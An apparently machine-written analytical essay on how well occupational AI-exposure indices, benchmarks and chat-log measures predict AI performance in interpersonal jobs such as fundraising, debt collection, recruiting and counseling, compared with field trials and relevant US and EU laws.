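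Employers also limit the AI's authority. The lender's AI could accept a promise to pay by the end of the day, but no later. The AI interviewer could not hire anyone, and it told applicants so at the start. An AI that has to stop where a person would make a concession does only part of the job, however well it talks. Giving it more authority would make it more useful but would also make its mistakes more serious.

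The effect of disclosing that a caller is AI varies widely between settings. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Luo and others in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human sellers, but their success rate fell by about 80% if they began by saying they were AI. The interview agent also began by saying it was AI, and only 5% of applicants ended the call because of it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the applicants wanted something from the call and the loan customers didn't. If so, disclosure should reduce success most in cold calling and debt collection, and least where the other person asked for the conversation.

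These conditions decide what a case costs. A rough formula is

C = a + e × h + f × L

where a is the AI's cost per case, e is the share of cases that reach a person, h is the cost of that person's time, f is the extra risk of a serious failure compared with human staff, and L is what such a failure costs. Suppose the AI costs $0.50 per chat, staff alone would cost $4, and 30% of chats reach a person. The cost is then $1.70. If those customers are angry and take twice as long, it rises to $2.90. One extra failure in 20,000 chats, at $50,000 each, adds another $2.50 and makes the AI dearer than the staff it replaced.

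Firms can't pass liability for errors on to the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The sum was small, but in counseling the worst failure is a client's death, which no plausible saving per session would offset.

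### Work that the law reserves for people

Laws can keep AI out of a job however well it performs in trials. Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for administration and for support such as keeping notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000.

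In the Swedish trial of feedback on therapy homework, a psychologist approved every AI message before it went out. The Illinois law allows AI to draft treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them, but it is debatable whether it would allow AI-written feedback to clients on the same terms. The law also exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. People in Illinois can therefore still tell a general-purpose chatbot about their troubles, but companies may not sell them an AI therapist.

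Other states have mostly regulated what companies may claim. Nevada, also in 2025, barred AI providers from presenting their systems as capable of providing mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. In October 2025, California enacted one law that forbids AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence and another that requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Accurately presented chatbots can operate under these rules, so they restrict deployment much less than the Illinois ban does.

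The law restricts AI callers more than human ones. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which generally requires a person's prior consent to such calls. A human fundraiser may therefore ring a stranger's mobile phone where an AI fundraiser may not. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, which rules out the undisclosed AI collectors that beat human staff. Illinois also requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. Consent is fairly easy for a recruiter to get, because applicants are already on the call, but much harder for a debt collector, who would have to ask people who don't want to be found.

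## Index scores and test results for the same tasks

Fundraisers and bill collectors both try to get people to hand over money, and the AIOE ranks them at the 84th and 85th percentiles of US occupations. In tests, however, AI raised more than professional fundraisers did but collected less than a lender's own staff. Judged against test results, index scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do the interpersonal part of a job. Most attempts to combine the two kinds of evidence add more ratings or use tests in which no one responds to the AI.

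### Six jobs, one task each

The labels and ranks for fundraisers and bill collectors come from Singulariki, a website that compiles published exposure data. Its pages *Direct fundraising or financing activities* (2026) and *Confer with customers by telephone or in person* list the task labels from *GPTs are GPTs*. Its *Fundraisers* page and its page on bill collectors list the ranks. The evidence for the other four jobs comes from the AIOE, Microsoft's scores for groups of occupations, and the clauses of the 2023 rubric.

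| Job | O*NET task | Index evidence | Closest test | Verdict on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser | Secure donations from individuals or companies | E2; 40th percentile on Microsoft's score | Claude raised about three times as much as canvassers by text | Too low for small written appeals |
| Bill collector | Confer with customers about overdue payments | E2; 76th percentile on Microsoft's score | A scripted AI caller recovered less than staff | Too high for that caller |
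| Purchasing agent | Negotiate contracts with suppliers | Fourth-highest AIOE | GPT-5 took a larger share than business students when only price was open | Roughly right, for the wrong reason |
| Recruiter | Interview job applicants | The rubric points to E0 | A voice agent's interviews led to more job offers than recruiters' did | Too low |
| Mental health counselor | Counsel clients | 0.25 on Microsoft's score | Chatbots eased depression somewhat compared with no treatment | Unsettled |
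| Home health aide | Talk or read to patients | 0.04 on Microsoft's score | None | Right about lifting, untested on talk |

An E2 label implies that fundraising with AI needs extra software, but in the Save the Children experiment Claude raised more than the canvassers with only a prompt and a chat window. O*NET's task also covers corporate donors, though, and the experiment didn't test AI on company sponsorships or large gifts that take months to win.

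Chat logs would not have shown this result. According to Singulariki, the fundraising task people most often brought to Claude was writing speeches, press releases and other promotional material. Building relationships with donors was also among the top eight tasks, but asking for donations was not.

The label for bill collectors is higher than the rubric would lead one to expect. The task is a conversation by telephone or in person, and the clause on human interaction seems to put such work at E0. Yet the label is E2, and the raters apparently treated the rest of the job the same way. Singulariki lists the occupation's α as 0.4, β as 0.7 and ζ as 1.0. A ζ of 1 means that no task is E0. The figure is rounded, but core tasks count double, so a single core task at E0 would lower the score of this 15-task job by at least

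2 / (2 × 15) = 0.067

That would leave at most 0.93, which rounds to 0.9. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists persuading customers to pay as a separate task. Workers rate its importance at 4.3 out of 5, so it is almost certainly a core task, and its label must be E1 or E2. Anthropic's filter discards Claude use on E0 tasks, so it would keep any use of Claude to persuade debtors.

The Chinese lender's results make the E2 label look too high, because its AI caller did not meet the rubric's condition of equal quality. But that caller read from scripts, and at another firm, AI agents with suitable instructions collected more than employees did. The label could therefore still be right for a caller built on a language model. The raters had no collection results to go on, so if they were right, it was by luck.

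The Claude data on collectors have a different weakness, which is that only 53% of the conversations matched to this occupation were for work. The most common task was advising customers on how to repay debts, and many of the other conversations probably came from people with debts of their own. Singulariki also reports that a person was still needed in about 92% of the conversations about advising customers, based on a model's reading of them. This is weak evidence about voice agents, because Claude can't phone debtors from a chat window.

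Microsoft's score ranks collectors well above fundraisers, but the tests put them in the opposite order. The tests used very different systems, so this doesn't prove the ranking wrong. But neither Microsoft's score nor the AIOE would have changed if Claude had lost to the canvassers and the scripted caller had beaten the lender's staff.

The AIOE of purchasing agents would also be just as high if GPT-5 had bargained badly. The 2023 rubric came closer to the test results, since its clause on written negotiation fits the typed bargaining in which AI has done best. Neither the index nor the experiments can show whether AI would manage a supplier contract well for several years, which is also part of the O*NET task.

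Two clauses of the rubric point to E0 for recruiters, one on human interaction and one that bars AI from decisions about people's livelihoods, such as hiring. The trial in the Philippines supports the second clause more than the first, or at least doesn't challenge the second, because AI held the interviews and people made the decisions. Applicants also waited longer for an answer, a drawback that an index of time savings would miss.

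Microsoft's score and Frey and Osborne's probability suggest opposite conclusions about counselors. The trials don't establish which is more accurate, because none showed how a chatbot compares with a competent therapist seeing clients one to one. The low score for home health aides reflects the bathing and lifting in their work. O*NET also lists talking and reading to patients among their tasks, and none of the trials replaced that conversation with a chatbot.

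The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives each occupation one category, so it can't record any of these differences between tasks. Collectors probably fall in one of its upper groups, since they rank at the 85th percentile on the AIOE, the 95th on ζ and the 76th on Microsoft's score. Fundraisers are harder to place because their theoretical ranks are high (84th on the AIOE and 76th on ζ), but they are only at the 40th percentile on one of the two log-based measures. The Bureau takes the median of those two measures, which is the same as their average. If fundraisers were at the 70th percentile on the other measure, Anthropic's (an invented figure), their log-based rank would be 55, which matches neither source.

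### Five criteria for a measure

A useful measure of deployable capability would cover many tasks, evaluate current AI, compare it with competent workers, record the outcome that matters, and use real conditions. No approach meets all five criteria.

| Approach | Coverage | AI assumed or tested | Human baseline | Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | Nearly every occupation | Ten applications, 2020 data | None | None | None |
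| *GPTs are GPTs* | About 19,000 tasks | Text-only model of early 2023 | An imagined average worker | Estimated time saved | Imagined |
| Chat logs | Tasks people bring to one company's product | Products of 2024 and 2025 | None | Whether the chat seemed to succeed | Real use, unknown results |
| Worker survey | Ten activities per occupation | Whatever workers used in 2025 and 2026 | None | Regular use | Real workplaces |
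| Experiments | One or a few tasks each | GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | Students to professionals | Opinions, donations, deals, symptoms | Volunteers, mostly by text |
| Field trials | One task in one firm | Scripted callers to voice agents of 2025 | The firm's own staff | Repayments, hires, repeat contacts | Real customers |

There is a trade-off between covering many tasks and observing performance on them. Hackenburg and colleagues used 18,978 conversations to compare AI with people on political persuasion and one charity appeal. Using as many for each of O*NET's 18,838 tasks would take more than 350 million conversations. Rating the tasks takes almost no effort by comparison, but it doesn't involve observing any conversations.

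Field trials best meet the last three criteria but can be the weakest on the date of the AI. The most detailed study of debt collection tested an AI caller that the lender introduced in 2018, which is older technology than the 2023 raters had in mind. Longer trials make this problem worse, because the firm may have replaced the system before the results are available.

A survey is more current, but it measures use. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Two collectors with the same duties may therefore work very differently, and a single score for their occupation can't reflect that. Logs come from chat products. Putka and colleagues object that these represent only a few of the ways organisations can use AI, so findings from them may not extend to other systems.

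The right measure depends on the decision. A state agency ranking hundreds of occupations for retraining money needs broad coverage and can tolerate errors on individual tasks. A clinic deciding whether to let a chatbot see patients has only one task to consider and should give far more weight to the human baseline and the outcome.

### The OECD's scale for social interaction

In 2025, the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI in nine areas, including language, problem solving and social interaction. Each area is rated from 1 to 5, with 5 the closest to full human ability. The OECD put the AI systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction. Level 2 means that they could pick up basic social signals and adapt a little from experience.

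Unlike the AIOE, the indicators give social ability a place of its own. To turn them into a score for jobs, the OECD proposed rating each task by the levels it requires of a person and comparing these with what AI has reached. It calls the result the Catch-Up Index. As Putka and colleagues describe it, the occupation's score is an average of the gaps, weighted by importance:

C = Σ wᵢ (Rᵢ − Aᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

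Rᵢ is the level the job requires in area i, Aᵢ is the level AI has reached, and wᵢ is the importance of that area. Suppose a collector needs level 3 in language, 4 in social interaction and 2 in problem solving, while AI is at levels 3, 2 and 2. The gaps are 0, 2 and 0, and their unweighted average is 0.67. A clerk who needs levels 4, 2 and 3 has gaps of 1, 0 and 1, which also average 0.67. The two jobs get the same score even though AI faces one serious obstacle in the collector's job and two small ones in the clerk's.

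As of June 2026, Putka and colleagues knew of no attempt to apply the indicators to tasks or occupations at scale. If they were applied, the social interaction scale might mispredict results for some of the jobs above, because AI has out-persuaded people without the social understanding that the scale's higher levels describe. A low rating on the scale is better evidence about counseling, where the worker has to notice how a client is reacting, than about a ten-minute charity appeal.

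### Indices built on benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks for AI models. An index can use benchmark scores instead of raters' guesses, so that its exposure scores rise when models do better on the tests.

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*, used 383 benchmarks. For each one, they took the best score by each AI company's models and averaged these across companies for every year from 2023 to 2025. A program then compared the wording of each benchmark's description with O*NET's definitions of abilities, skills and knowledge, and linked each benchmark to the definitions it most resembled. The exposure of a skill is the average score on its linked benchmarks:

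E = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

p is the score on a linked benchmark, from 0 to 1, and m is the number of linked benchmarks. Cantarella and colleagues then weighted each skill's exposure by the skill's importance in the occupation.

The index covers every skill on O*NET's list, including Persuasion, Negotiation and Social Perceptiveness. But the scores for these skills depend on which benchmarks happen to have similar-sounding descriptions. If the closest match for Persuasion were a quiz about spotting weak arguments in essays, and models scored 0.9 on it, Persuasion would get 0.9 even though the quiz involves no persuading. With a harder quiz on which models scored 0.4, Persuasion would get 0.4 and seem much safer from AI. None of the benchmark source's eight categories, which include reasoning, mathematics, vision and coding, is about dealing with people. The scores also have no common human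 baseline, so a typical worker might do better than 0.9 on one test and worse than 0.4 on another.

Cantarella and colleagues also built a second measure from the number of AI publications that mention each capability. Deductive Reasoning has the highest exposure on the benchmark measure, while Stamina has the highest on the publication measure, probably because of research on robots. The two measures correlate at only 0.24 for individual capabilities within occupations, but at 0.79 for whole occupations, because averaging across capabilities hides most of the disagreement.

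Another hybrid measure, "effective AI coverage", combines chat logs with an estimate of success. Putka and colleagues report that this measure, by Appel and others at Anthropic, weights Claude's success rate on each task by the task's share of working time. It is closer to measuring performance than a count of conversations is, but it still measures how the chat went and not what happened afterwards.

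### GDPval and the missing other person

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, tests AI on work products instead of quiz questions. It covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

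GDPval has a much better human baseline than any exposure index, and people who know the job judge the quality of the work. Its weakness for interpersonal work is that the model receives a brief and some files and returns a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation, without dealing with anyone who might object, change the subject or hang up.

The choice of occupations narrows GDPval's coverage further. OpenAI chose the predominantly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector, and it used GPT-4o to classify their O*NET tasks, so a model's ratings of task descriptions helped decide which jobs to test here too. Of the six jobs above, only purchasing agents are in the benchmark. A GDPval task for them could involve comparing suppliers' quotes or drafting a contract, but the bargaining itself would be out of scope.

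Expert graders are also a weak substitute for the person who receives the letter or the offer. For interpersonal jobs, GDPval therefore measures much the same thing as the logs, which is the paperwork around the conversation, but far more carefully.

### The O*NET centre's 16 indices

The plan most likely to shape official scores comes from the report that Putka and colleagues wrote for the National Center for O*NET Development, which maintains the database. The 16 indices fall into four groups:

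- **Indices 1–4** cover knowledge and skills. Two of them would ask whether AI can show the level of knowledge or skill a job requires, and the other two whether a listed skill is related to AI.
- **Indices 5–8** cover tasks, both one by one and as a set for the whole occupation.
- **Indices 9–12** do the same for contextual performance, such as volunteering to mentor new staff.
- **Indices 13–16** cover the whole job, as described by O*NET or by job advertisements.

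The skill index would improve on earlier indices for interpersonal work by rating Persuasion, Negotiation and Social Perceptiveness directly, at the level each occupation needs. The indices for whole occupations would also improve on them, by asking raters to consider all the tasks together, so that one essential conversation could count for more than a dozen routine tasks. Putka and colleagues also recognise that a system can perform a task well without having the underlying skill, as a calculator gets sums right without understanding mathematics. The same may be true of o3's success at persuasion.

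They expect AI to affect contextual performance less than tasks, but contextual performance is not the same as interpersonal work. For a debt collector, persuading a debtor is a task, while helping a new colleague recover from an abusive call is contextual performance. The expectation is plausible where a worker has to notice that a colleague is struggling. However, the customer service trials provide some evidence against it, because the AI assistant, which helped the least experienced agents most, gave them the kind of advice they might otherwise have got from a helpful colleague.

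The proposed indices may not be able to test the expectation. O*NET has no lists of contextual behaviors, so language models would write the lists and then rate AI's ability to perform the behaviors. Those ratings may only repeat the common view that cooperation is a human strength.

Putka and colleagues plan to check reliability by running each prompt several times on several models. A standard estimate for such a design is

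reliability = T / (T + M / m + R / (m × r))

T is how much the tasks really differ in their ratings, M is the disagreement between models, R is the variation between runs of one model, m is the number of models and r is the number of runs of each. With invented values of T = 1, M = 0.6 and R = 0.2, three models with five runs each give a reliability of 0.82, and six give 0.90. But if every model underrates AI's ability to negotiate, the formula counts that shared error in T, as a real difference between tasks, and not in M or R.

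The other planned checks compare the indices with one another, with earlier indices and in some cases with experts' ratings. None compares the indices with a test of AI doing the work.

The O*NET centre could rerun the prompts whenever the technology or the job descriptions changed, and Putka and colleagues suggest showing how each occupation's scores change from quarter to quarter. Replacing one of the rating models could also change the scores, so they recommend evaluating any new model before using it.

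They also prefer indices that don't depend on outside data, since nobody guarantees that outsiders will maintain it. That is sensible for a government database, but it discourages the use of trial results. Their proposal could still allow for these results, because the prompts could refer to a separate paper on the current state of AI at work, which a language model would write before each update. That paper could include the results for fundraisers, debt collectors and recruiters, along with the human baseline and the date of each system. Much would depend on which trials the model found, since the passages that Mouchel and colleagues gave their raters probably included no trials of therapy chatbots. There would be no trial to include for a home health aide's conversations with patients.
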